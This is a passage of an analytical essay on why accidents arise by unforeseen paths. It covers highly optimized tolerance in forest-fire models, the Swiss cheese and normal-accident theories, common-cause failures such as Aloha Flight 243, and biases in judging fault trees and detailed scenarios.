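Evidence about a particular strange scenario can make that scenario likely. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer based the warning on such evidence, the near miss at Davis-Besse. The general observation that nuclear accidents tend to be surprising would have supported any other story about a reactor just as much.

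### The forester's bargain

In the plant, obscure paths are dangerous because there are so many of them. They can also be dangerous because each failure does more damage. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, describe a simple imaginary forest in which careful planning has this effect. (Carlson is a physicist and Doyle works on control systems.)

The forest is a square grid, and each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing happens. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The forester knows how likely the spark is to land in each cell, but not where it will land. The forester wants to maximise the yield, which is the average share of the grid that still holds living trees afterwards.

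Once randomly planted trees fill somewhat over half the cells, connected trees begin to stretch across the whole forest, and one spark can burn much of it. Beyond that density, additional trees soon lower the yield. A forester who chooses the cells can do much better by leaving lines of them empty as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle reached yields above 0.9 with a simple procedure that starts with an empty 32 by 32 grid and adds one tree at a time, always where it raises the expected yield most.

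The resulting forest consists of compact patches of very different sizes, separated by firebreaks. Firebreaks take up space that could hold trees, so the forester puts most of them where sparks are likely. Fires that start there stay small, and the large fires start where the forester thought sparks were unlikely. Carlson and Doyle call this state *highly optimized tolerance*.

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches should be. They replaced the grid with continuous land, on which the forester weighs two costs:

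- **Fire.** If *p* is the chance of a spark per hectare and *s* is the area of the surrounding patch, the expected loss per hectare is *p × s*.
- **Firebreaks.** A patch's boundary grows with the square root of its area, so the length of firebreak needed per hectare shrinks as 1/√*s*. Making patches four times as large halves it.

The best patch size is the one at which making the patch slightly larger would add as much in fire losses as it saved in firebreaks. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives *s* proportional to *p*^(−2/3). In a space with *d* dimensions (this *d* has nothing to do with defences), the rule is

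*s ∝ p^(−d/(d+1))*

In two dimensions, then, a region with a thousandth of the sparks per hectare gets patches 100 times larger.

Suppose a forest has 100 hectares along a busy road and 1,000 quiet hectares further in, where sparks are a thousand times rarer per hectare. The forester divides the roadside into patches of one hectare and the quiet part into patches of 100. Over a long period in which the forester replants after every fire, 1,000 fires start by the road and 10 start in the quiet part, and each part loses 1,000 hectares. About 99 percent of the fires start by the road, as anyone would expect, but all the large ones start in the quiet part.

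The forester could prevent those large fires by using one-hectare patches everywhere. The quiet part would then lose only 10 hectares over the whole period, but it would need ten times as much firebreak. By the forester's measure, preventing the large fires isn't worth the timber lost to the extra firebreak.

Claim (a) therefore depends on what counts as a failure. If every fire counts, almost all of this forest's failures come by expected paths, but if only fires above 50 hectares count, all of them come by unexpected ones. The forester made no mistake in leaving room for large fires in places where sparks rarely fall. They are part of the best available plan for maximising the average yield, given an accurate map of where sparks fall.

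### A wrong map or a missing firebreak

The plan suits one pattern of sparks and can do very badly with another. Suppose walkers spread through the whole forest, making sparks equally likely on every hectare. About 91 percent of fires now start in the quiet part, because it has 91 percent of the land, and each burns 100 hectares. The average fire grows from about 2 hectares to about 91, although the firebreaks have not changed. Carlson and Doyle found that, more generally, when a forest is planned for one concentrated pattern of sparks and then exposed to even ones, larger fires are more frequent than smaller ones, because a large patch catches more sparks.

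The other weakness is a gap in a firebreak. A single tree growing in a cell meant to be empty lets fire into the next patch, and in the quiet part this joins two patches of 100 hectares. Such small changes make almost no difference to a randomly planted forest, which has no planned firebreaks, but that forest also yields much less timber. The planned forest copes well with the dangers its designer had in mind and badly with others, a combination Doyle and Carlson (2000) call "robust, yet fragile" in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*.

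The threat model for the Key Bridge was in effect outdated, because it assumed the smaller ships of earlier decades. Fukushima's was wrong from the start, because it left out large earthquakes directly offshore.

An investigator can't easily tell from a single large fire in a quiet place whether the forester's map was wrong, because such fires happen occasionally when the map is accurate and often when it isn't. The investigator would need to know how often sparks had been landing there, including those that went out by themselves. Near misses are valuable for the same reason. A flooded pump room at another plant is evidence of how often floods happen, even if no reactor melts.

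### Giving up a little yield to avoid ruin

Newman and colleagues object to maximising the average yield even when the map is right and the firebreaks are intact. In an average, losing a whole forest counts no more than losing a hundredth of it a hundred times, although the owner can recover from the small losses but perhaps not from the large one. They compare this to gambling, where a player who always maximises the total return is certain to go broke eventually, but can avoid ruin by accepting a lower return.

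Their alternative forester has the same total amount of firebreak but scores a fire that burns a share *s* of the forest by the utility function

*u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α*

When *α* is 1, this is the share of the forest left standing, and the forester plans as before. Lower values of *α* give disproportionately more weight to large losses. When *α* is −5, losing 90 percent of the forest is over 3,000 times as bad as losing half of it. When *α* is below zero, the penalty grows without limit as the loss approaches the entire forest, so the forester will never accept a plan that risks losing everything at once.

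Such a forester moves some firebreaks from the busy places to the quiet ones. The largest patches shrink, so the small ones have to grow a little. Newman and colleagues tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The mean yield was 0.904 for the forester who maximised it, 0.900 when *α* was −3 and 0.888 when *α* was −5. By giving up less than 2 percent of the timber, the forester eliminated fires that burn the whole forest and made other very large fires much rarer. Fires still occurred, and the small ones burned slightly more.

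Newman and colleagues also expect the cautious forest to hold up better if the map is wrong or a firebreak has a gap, because two merged patches are less of a disaster if neither was very large. They did not test this, though it is hard to see why it would fail in this model. Carlson and Doyle similarly suggest that engineers can make a system more robust to design flaws by aiming for less than the maximum yield.

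The cautious plan is attractive for threat models because the forester does not have to believe any particular story about how a fire would start in the quiet part. A firebreak there stops a fire whether it starts from a walker's cigarette, a lightning strike or a cause nobody has thought of. The dolphins that protect the Delaware Memorial Bridge's piers from ship collisions work the same way.

Newman and colleagues warn that caution could have greater drawbacks in other versions of the model, for example where firebreaks are expensive. Caution can also weaken protection against everyday problems. *Evaluating fuelbreak strategies for compartmentalizing a fire-prone forest landscape in Alberta, Canada* describes a planning method for a real landscape that maps how far fire could spread from each starting point in the worst case. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be less effective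 where small fires dominate, and they partly corrected for this by also accounting for how likely each spread was. An owner who has many forests and can absorb an occasional large loss may do best to maximise the average outcome.

### How far to trust the forest

Carlson and Doyle say that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". One of its flaws is that it understates the cost of firebreaks. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle note that a firebreak one cell wide across a grid of *N* by *N* cells uses only 1/*N* of the land. On a large enough grid, the forester could cut the land into tiny patches and prevent practically all fire damage while giving up almost no land. Real firebreaks cost money to cut and maintain, however large the forest. The continuous version of the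 model avoids this problem by including the cost of firebreaks explicitly.

That continuous version predicts far fewer very large fires, relative to small ones, than real forests have. In the model, the number of fires of at least a given size is proportional to that size to the power −3/2, so fires at least ten times as large should be about 32 times as rare. Newman and colleagues compare this with a measured power of about −1/2 for real forest fires, which makes fires at least ten times as large only about three times as rare.

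A variant with a fixed budget fits much better. In it, Doyle and Carlson's planner sorts possible events into categories by probability and divides a limited amount of protection among them. In two dimensions the predicted power is −1/2, which matches the measured value. In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (2005), Moritz, Morais and colleagues found that this variant closely matched several fire records, including 4,284 fires on US wildlife lands and 298 in the Australian Capital Territory. In the Los Padres National Forest in California, the 15 largest of some 800 fires, about 2 percent, accounted for half of the area burned over 85 years. Apart from a cut-off for very small events, a category with a thousandth of another's probability still has losses about 100 times larger in this variant.

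However, a good fit to fire sizes does not show that large fires happen where people or nature provided little protection. Moritz and colleagues say their findings do not prove the mechanism, and one of their results gives a reason to doubt it. They ran a detailed simulation of fires in the mountains near Los Angeles, with realistic slopes, plants and weather. It matched the real distribution of sizes almost perfectly, although sparks were equally likely everywhere and nobody had optimised anything. With sparks spread that evenly, Carlson and Doyle's forester would make all the patches the same size, and no fire would be much larger than the rest. In the simulation the largest fires coincided at least partly with extreme weather, and in the real records they were strongly associated with the hot, dry Santa Ana winds. One can treat a rare wind, rather than a rare spark, as the unlikely event,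 but then the match is little evidence of where anybody placed the firebreaks.

The exact shape of the curve is also weak evidence. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, review several rival explanations for why large events are so common in complex systems, and note that quite different curves can look alike over a limited range. The sizes of wildfires on US federal land do not follow a single power law from the smallest to the largest. *Spatial and temporal pattern of wildfires in California from 2000 to 2019* reports that five different curves, each allowing for frequent large fires, all captured the main features of the Californian data. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to get theirs. These objections matter a great deal to someone who wants to explain power laws, but less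 to a planner. The reason to leave larger patches where sparks are rarer is that protection takes resources, and that reason would still hold if the exact curve were different.

The assumption of a single forester probably matters more. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the forester with many self-interested owners, each managing their own land. An owner has little reason to pay for a firebreak that mainly protects the neighbours, so nobody may be minimising the damage to the whole forest. The Iberian grid, with its separately protected generators, was closer to this arrangement.

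## How small faults and wrong beliefs get through layers of defence

Few single devices could stop 99.9 percent of accidents, as the better defences at the chemical plant did, so engineers usually reach such figures by placing several weaker defences one behind another. Suppose a relief valve, an alarm and a trained operator each stop 90 percent of the accidents that reach them. If they fail independently, only one accident in a thousand gets past all three. That accident is a conjunction of three fairly ordinary failures. Anyone describing it beforehand would have to include all three, and each extra layer of defence would add another. This is one reason to expect claim (b) to hold for well-defended systems.

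### Reason's slices of cheese

The best-known account of how accidents get through layers of defence is by the British psychologist James Reason. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates active failures from latent ones. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by pilots, operators and other front-line staff, and they have immediate effects. Latent failures are faults that come from decisions by designers, managers or maintenance staff and lie dormant in the system. An accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" that runs through every layer of defence at once. In the version that made the idea famous, each layer is a slice of Swiss cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

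The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* had several such holes when it left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized. In a later book chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason lists the conditions that contributed. The ship had two officers to supervise three widely spaced jobs. The captain had no direct way of knowing whether the doors were open, and under the ship's reporting system he took silence to mean that they were shut. Managers had turned down a request for warning lights on the bridge because of the expense, though other ferries in the fleet later got them for a few hundred pounds each. The ship was also top-heavy, and an unusually high tide at an unsuitable dock had left its bow low in the water.

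To show how much such background faults matter, Reason cites an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 significant events from 1983 and 1984. People were responsible for at least 92 percent of these causes, but only about 8 percent began with operators. Most of the rest began with maintenance work or with decisions higher up. Reason concludes that safety staff should spend less effort on triggers, which they can never list completely, and more on latent failures, which they can find beforehand if they know the system well and have access to it. He concedes that the theory would have a problem if people could recognise latent failures only after an accident.

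Richard Cook, a physician who studied failures in medicine and other complex work, was less hopeful on this point. He argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain many flaws, each too small to cause an accident alone, and that it is hard to tell beforehand which might contribute to one. The flaws also keep changing as the technology and the organisation change. A safety device or an alert operator usually stops a developing accident early, so a catastrophe requires several failures together. Cook rejects the search for a "root cause" because each fault was necessary and only all of them together were sufficient.

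That explanation of why the *Herald* capsized seems right, but some of the faults were better places to intervene than others. A light on the bridge would have cost far less than a third officer or a more stable ship.

### A hundred accidents at sea

Wagenaar and Groeneweg (1987), in *Accidents at Sea*, listed the causes of each of 100 shipping accidents. According to Rothblum, Wheal and colleagues (2002), in *Human Factors in Incident Investigation and Analysis*, the median accident had 23 causes, and none had fewer than 7 or more than 58. Human error contributed to 96 of the accidents. In 93 of them people made several errors, usually with two or more people making about two each. Wagenaar and Groeneweg judged that removing any one of these errors would have prevented the accident.

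Rothblum and colleagues conclude, encouragingly, that preventing any one of the errors would have prevented the accident. But this follows from calling each error "necessary", and it helps a crew only if they can tell which of today's small lapses to worry about. Wagenaar's phrase "the impossible accident" refers to this difficulty. Reason explains in his chapter on violations that the crew of the *Herald* had probably broken the same rules before without harm, and that nobody could predict how this lapse would combine with the other causes. None of them could foresee the accident, but it could still have been physically easy and even fairly likely.

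Many of the 23 causes in the median accident must be conditions that hold most of the time, such as a small crew, or that tend to occur together, as tiredness and inattention do. If each cause were instead present on 1 percent of voyages and independent of the others, all 23 would coincide on one voyage in 10⁴⁶, and no ship would ever have had such an accident. Even if each independent cause were present on half of all voyages, all 23 would coincide on only one voyage in about 8.4 million.

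The count also depends on how finely the investigators divide up the events. Because the study covered only accidents, we can't learn from it how many ships made as many errors and arrived safely. It shows that investigators who look closely at a shipping accident nearly always find a conjunction, but it is much weaker evidence that the conjunction was a remarkable coincidence.

### Perrow's normal accidents

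Charles Perrow, the sociologist who built his theory around Three Mile Island, argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that in certain systems even remarkable coincidences are bound to happen. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technology and risk, sets out the argument step by step. As Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, puts it, no large system runs without stuck valves, blown fuses and obscured warning lights. Engineers ignore most combinations of these because each combination is so improbable. But a system with millions of interacting parts has billions of possible combinations, and some of them will occur. ("Normal" here means inevitable. Perrow thought that most accidents were of other kinds.)

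Two properties make a system prone to such accidents:

- **Interactive complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar or hard to see. On an assembly line, by contrast, each step affects the next in a sequence that anyone can follow.
- **Tight coupling.** Effects spread quickly and automatically, so people have little time or room to intervene. In a university, by contrast, the collapse of the sociology department does not soon bring down the physics department.

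An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow rated nuclear power stations as both highly complex and very tightly coupled.

The combinations are easy to count in an invented case. Suppose a plant has 500 possible minor faults, each present on 1 percent of days and independent of the others, so that on an average day five are present. The number of different sets of three faults is

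*500 × 499 × 498 / 6 ≈ 20.7 million*

and the chance that all three faults in a given set are present on a given day is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Suppose also that only one set in a million is dangerous and the others do no harm. That leaves about 21 dangerous sets, and the plant's accident rate is

*20.7 × 0.000001 × 365 ≈ 0.0076 a year*

or one accident about every 130 years. If 400 such plants are running, they have about three accidents a year between them. After each one, an inquiry could truthfully report that the three faults had only a one-in-a-million chance of coinciding that day.

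On the same figures, each plant would have just two of the three faults in a dangerous set on about two days a year, or roughly 300 near misses for every accident. Rothblum and colleagues cite an estimate of about 600 for real accidents, but the similarity is a coincidence, because the 300 follows from the assumption that each fault is present on 1 percent of days. A plant whose staff recognised and investigated these near misses could learn about some of its dangerous combinations decades before an accident. The engineer at Babcock & Wilcox identified one such combination from the near miss at Davis-Besse.

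The example also supports Reason's advice about where to direct effort. If the managers respond to an accident by making that set of three faults harmless, they remove one of the 21 dangerous sets, and future accidents fall by about 5 percent. If they instead halve the time each fault is present, by repairing faults sooner, accidents fall to about an eighth of their previous rate, because each of the three faults in a set is half as likely to be present. They can do this without knowing which sets are dangerous.

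Perrow was more pessimistic. He held that good management cannot prevent normal accidents altogether, so the only complete defence is not to build certain systems. The calculated accident rate also never reaches zero, but an accident every thousand years is very different from one every 130. Whether the lower rate is acceptable depends on how bad the accident would be.

### When one cause opens several holes

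The 500 faults coincide by chance, but critics of the Swiss cheese model object that holes in real defences don't. In the usual version of the model, the holes "open and close at random" (Perneger 2005, *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*). In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) reply that risk depends on how a system is put together, because its parts can interact to cause an accident even when each one works to its specification. They also argue that disasters such as Chernobyl and Fukushima were not freak accidents, because people knew about the hazards and social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting.

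The criticism fits the famous picture better than it fits Reason's 1990 paper. Reason traced latent failures to senior managers, and a single decision of theirs can weaken several layers at once. Poor training, for instance, can leave a plant with operators who misread alarms and fitters who install them badly. Perneger points out that the simplified drawing of 2000 left out the causal pathways in Reason's earlier versions. Reason once added a mouse nibbling at one slice to suggest that defences wear away over time, but the picture remained static, as Safeguard's *pure reason* observes.

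The estimated chance of failure depends heavily on whether the holes are random. American regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which is about 114,000 years. Nobody can test for that directly, so engineers install backups and multiply the probabilities, as Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option*. If one component has a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period, two of them have a 0.00000001 chance of both failing, provided they fail independently.

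They often don't. Downer gives three examples from aviation and spaceflight:

- In June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into a cloud of volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had thought this so improbable that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had dropped out of the cloud.
- In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three of its hydraulic systems. The crew lost normal control of the aircraft.
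- In June 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too big to handle. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason a few milliseconds later.

A simple formula shows how much a common cause can matter. Let each backup fail with probability *p*, and let a fraction *β* of its failures come from a cause that disables all the backups together. The chance that two backups both fail is then very nearly

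*βp + ((1 − β)p)²*

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. Two independent backups would both fail with probability 0.0001, so a joint failure is about eleven times as likely when a tenth of each backup's failures come from a shared cause. The table extends the calculation to more backups.

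| Number of backups | No shared causes | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

When backups share a tenth of their causes of failure, adding a third makes hardly any difference, and a fourth makes even less. Separating the existing two so that they share only a hundredth of those causes cuts joint failures by about four fifths. This could mean moving a generator upstairs or using software from a different team. At Fukushima, a single wave disabled all but one of the emergency generators.

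Perneger asked 85 people, mostly in health-care quality and policy, who said they knew the Swiss cheese model well, how to make a hospital safer according to the model. Of these, 89 percent chose plugging a hole and only 32 percent chose adding a slice; Perneger counted both as correct. A new slice adds little if its holes are in the same places as those in the other slices, so the people who didn't choose it were partly right, though perhaps not for this reason.

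Common causes also make many million-to-one coincidences more likely than they look. Suppose that, for one of the 21 dangerous sets at the plant with 500 faults, a tenth of the occurrences of each of the three faults come from the same spells of freezing weather. All three would then be present on about one day in a thousand, and the plant would have an accident in less than three years, on average, instead of 130. An investigator who multiplied the three separate probabilities would still report odds of a million to one. Cook's rule that a catastrophe requires several failures therefore needs qualifying, because one event can be enough to disable all the defences.

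### The roof of Flight 243

A common cause can also be a mistaken belief. On 28 April 1988, Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 flying between Hawaiian islands, lost an eighteen-foot length of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer argues that Perrow's theory misses this kind of accident. He calls it an *epistemic accident*, which happens because a technical assumption turns out to be wrong, although engineers had good reasons for holding it.

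The 737 had two main defences against metal fatigue, the gradual weakening and cracking of metal under repeated stress. The first was routine inspection, since engineers believed that fatigue cracks grew slowly enough to be found long before the skin could burst. The second was a grid of metal "tear straps" that divided the skin into panels ten inches square. If a crack broke through, the straps were supposed to turn it aside, so that the skin flapped open around one panel and let the air out without threatening the rest of the fuselage. For extra safety, the design allowed for a crack of up to 40 inches across two panels. The designers expected the worst damage to come from a broken engine blade and had estimated how big a hole it would make.

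Boeing tested these beliefs. It pressurised and depressurised half a section of fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the aircraft's intended life, and no major cracks appeared. It also drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section to imitate a loose engine blade, and the skin flapped open as planned. When some aircraft in service were approaching the end of their design life, Boeing bought and tested an old airframe, which also performed as the calculations predicted.

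On Flight 243, almost imperceptible cracks had formed around many rivet holes in a row. They suddenly joined into one crack longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not contain. Boeing and the airlines knew about such cracks but did not consider them a significant danger, because they thought no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

The tests had missed this for several reasons. Sheets of the aircraft's skin had not bonded properly, so salt water had got between them, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. The aircraft was also 19 years old and had flown many short trips in the warm, salty air of Hawaii. Boeing's test fuselage was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory. The old airframe that Boeing bought was also properly bonded and had not flown in Hawaii. The blade test could not have revealed the problem because it was based on the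 assumption that blades would make the largest holes. One misunderstanding of how cracks grow therefore made both the inspections and the straps ineffective, much as the ash disabled four engines.

Downer thinks the belief was reasonable, since it rested on laboratory research and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. A fully representative test would have had to run for decades on hundreds of aircraft, with every combination of climate and manufacturing flaw, and the airlines were in effect running that test on passenger flights.

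The accident may have been more foreseeable than Downer claims. The industry had long known that imperfections in some early 737s made their skins crack. A sceptical engineer might have asked for a fatigue test on one badly bonded fuselage in salty air. That is much less testing than Downer's ideal programme, although a short test might not have given the corrosion time to develop. The NTSB also blamed Aloha's maintenance, but the airline replied that the aircraft complied with all the regulator's requirements. How much testing is reasonable is a matter of judgement, so the boundary between an epistemic accident and an oversight is unclear.

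### Which accidents happen twice

Downer expects epistemic accidents, unlike normal accidents, to recur, because every aircraft built on a wrong belief contains the same error. Downer argues that if Flight 243 had disappeared into the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way. Something like this happened in 1954 to the de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. Investigators could not work out why the first one had crashed, because the wreck was in the sea. Within months, another Comet crashed from the same cause, metal fatigue that began at the corners of its square windows.

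Epistemic accidents also teach engineers something new. After Flight 243, engineers revised their understanding of fatigue and changed how they maintained ageing aircraft, and Downer reports that there has been no similar accident since. He thinks new designs are especially prone to epistemic accidents because engineers have less experience with them. This helps explain why aircraft makers were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials, despite the advantages. Downer thinks normal accidents teach engineers very little by comparison, since engineers already knew before Three Mile Island, for example, that valves sometimes stick.

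The claim that normal accidents do not recur depends on there being many dangerous combinations. If the 400 plants with 500 faults were identical, they would share the same 21 dangerous combinations, and each would cause an accident somewhere about every seven years. If an accident instead needs four faults, and one combination in a million is still dangerous, there are about 2,600 dangerous combinations. The 400 plants would then have nearly four accidents a year, but any particular combination would recur only about once in 680 years.

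Whether an accident can recur also depends on how one describes it. Downer says that the exact sequence at Three Mile Island might not happen again in ten thousand years. That may well be true of the full sequence, including the maintenance tag, but the central part had already happened at Davis-Besse eighteen months earlier. Engineers learned little about valves from the accident, but they could learn a good deal from it about what operators do when a rising gauge reading misleads them.

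### Defences that cause the accident

A defence sometimes helps to cause an accident. The explosions at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 happened during a test of a safety feature. If the plant had lost its outside power supply, the diesel generators would have needed two or three minutes to start driving the emergency cooling pumps. According to Reason's chapter on violations, electrical engineers from Moscow wanted to test a voltage generator meant to cover that delay.

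The test plan itself told the operators to disconnect the emergency core cooling system. During the test they let the power fall too low, which made the reactor unstable. They then disconnected more safety systems so that the engineers could repeat the test. Reason thinks the operators did not understand the basic physics of the reactor. The voltage generator was meant to be an extra defence and did no harm itself, but the staff disabled several working defences while trying to add it.

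In November 2025, a protective system directly caused an outage at Cloudflare, an American company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. Part of its service estimates whether each visitor is a person or a malicious program. *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage*, a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, draws on the company's own account to explain that a file used by this bot-detection software doubled in size. This took the file over a limit that programmers had set partly to stop the software from using too much memory. The software could not handle the error and crashed, and customers who had paid for protection from bots lost service.

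Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. The system kept recovering and failing again, because the network sometimes received good files and sometimes bad ones. The company's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down at about the same time, which made an attack look more plausible than the true explanation.

The same blog describes an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business a few weeks earlier. Automatic health checks that were supposed to take faulty servers out of use mistakenly removed healthy ones, which left less capacity for customers. Engineers had to turn off part of the automatic response by hand. Amazon then planned another automatic control to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove. The blogger accepts that this may be a sensible repair but notes that it makes the system even more complicated.

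Cook warns that remedies after an accident tend to make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, which creates new latent faults. Suppose the managers of the plant with 500 faults install a device that makes one dangerous set of three faults harmless but introduces ten new minor faults. The number of possible sets of three rises from 20.7 million to 22.0 million. If one in a million of the new sets is dangerous, the device adds about 1.3 dangerous sets on average and removes one, so the plant ends up slightly less safe.

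A defence can cause some accidents and still reduce the total. Suppose a plant would have one accident a year without a certain shutdown system. The system prevents 99 percent of these accidents but causes a new one every 50 years. The plant now has 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 accidents a year, and the shutdown system causes two thirds of them. An engineer who looked only at the accident reports might want to remove the system, but that would make accidents about 33 times as frequent.

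## How people misjudge strange scenarios and detailed stories

The calculations so far have mostly taken the probabilities as given, but in practice planners have to estimate many of them. Psychologists have found that people often underestimate the probability of causes missing from the list in front of them and overestimate the probability of a story with convincing details.

### What is missing from the list

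Engineers often draw what could go wrong as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Fault trees*, a set of experiments on how people respond when branches are missing. The main experiment, described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic et al., 1980), was about a car that won't start.

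One group of students saw a tree with six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh line for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged on each line. Two other groups did the same with three of the branches missing. Everyone was told that the branches probably did not cover all the possibilities. If the two groups had fully allowed for the missing branches, their estimates for "all other problems" would have equaled the first group's estimates for that line and the missing branches combined. The table compares their actual estimates with that standard.

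| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" should have got | "Other" got | Part of the missing share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

The rest of the missing share went to the branches that people could see. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive as laypeople. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics correctly moved two fifths of the missing share, while students with the same tree moved only a sixth. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still misplaced most of it.

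In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Someone who reads an incomplete threat model may therefore underestimate the total risk and look for it in the wrong places.

Filling the gap takes little writing. People judged a branch about as troublesome when it was only named as when it was described in full, so a planner at Fukushima could have written "water gets into the basement" without describing an earthquake. How planners divide problems into branches matters more. People judged that the same set of problems caused about 30 percent more failures when it was presented as two branches instead of one.

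Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why so little of the missing share moves. People may fail to think of causes they cannot see (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). They varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the error. Telling readers to distrust the list is therefore unlikely to help much, because somebody still has to think of the missing causes.

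Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, doubt that these explanations are enough. They propose that people first give every line an equal share and then adjust too little. People would therefore start "other" at about 14 percent on a form with seven lines and at 25 percent on a form with four, however much the missing branches matter. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. Both accounts could be partly right, and under either one, planners have reason to doubt a figure for "other causes" if they would have written a different one on a longer form.

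### How a list changes a judgment

Doctors make the same mistake with patients. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 percent. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis, a well-known cause of such pain, and two other conditions. They gave those three conditions and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent.

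Listing more possibilities can also change what people do. In another of these experiments, medical students considered the same patient, who had a fever and a headache. Twenty percent recommended a brain scan when the description named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32 percent did when it also named four more serious conditions.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description calls up some amount of evidence, or support, *s*. The judged probability of a hypothesis *H* against its alternative *A* is

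*s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))*

Suppose people assign 6 units of support to "a flat battery" and only 2 to "anything else." They will put the probability of "anything else" at 2/8, or 25 percent. If the list instead names three other causes, and people assign 2 units to each, the combined probability of those causes rises to 6/12, or 50 percent. Tversky and Koehler call this *unpacking*. Redelmeier and colleagues compare it to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the map gets more detailed.

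Importantly for strange scenarios, unpacking can also lower the probability people give, if the example it names is untypical. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) asked students questions such as how likely it was that a happy eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Some students saw a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and others an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a typical one and 44.6 percent with an untypical one. Logically, the untypical example should have made no difference, because the question still covered every kind of pet.

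The untypical example lowered the estimated probability only when it was part of the question. Students who had instead just memorised a list of words that included it gave an average of 55.0 percent. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) again found that untypical examples lowered the estimates and typical ones did not change them.

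If planners behave like these students, a strange example can make the whole class of events it illustrates seem less likely. They would judge "a ship loses power because of a badly placed label, or for some other reason" to be less likely than "a ship loses power". A planner who wants colleagues to take the class seriously should probably start with the class itself or an ordinary example of it, and mention the label later.

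### Details that make a story convincing

Details that fit the story have the opposite effect. In the best-known experiment in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Of 142 students, 85 percent thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

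The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but 57 percent of another group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely when the statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The students may also have taken "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible", as people often do in conversation. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman replaced the word with a bet.

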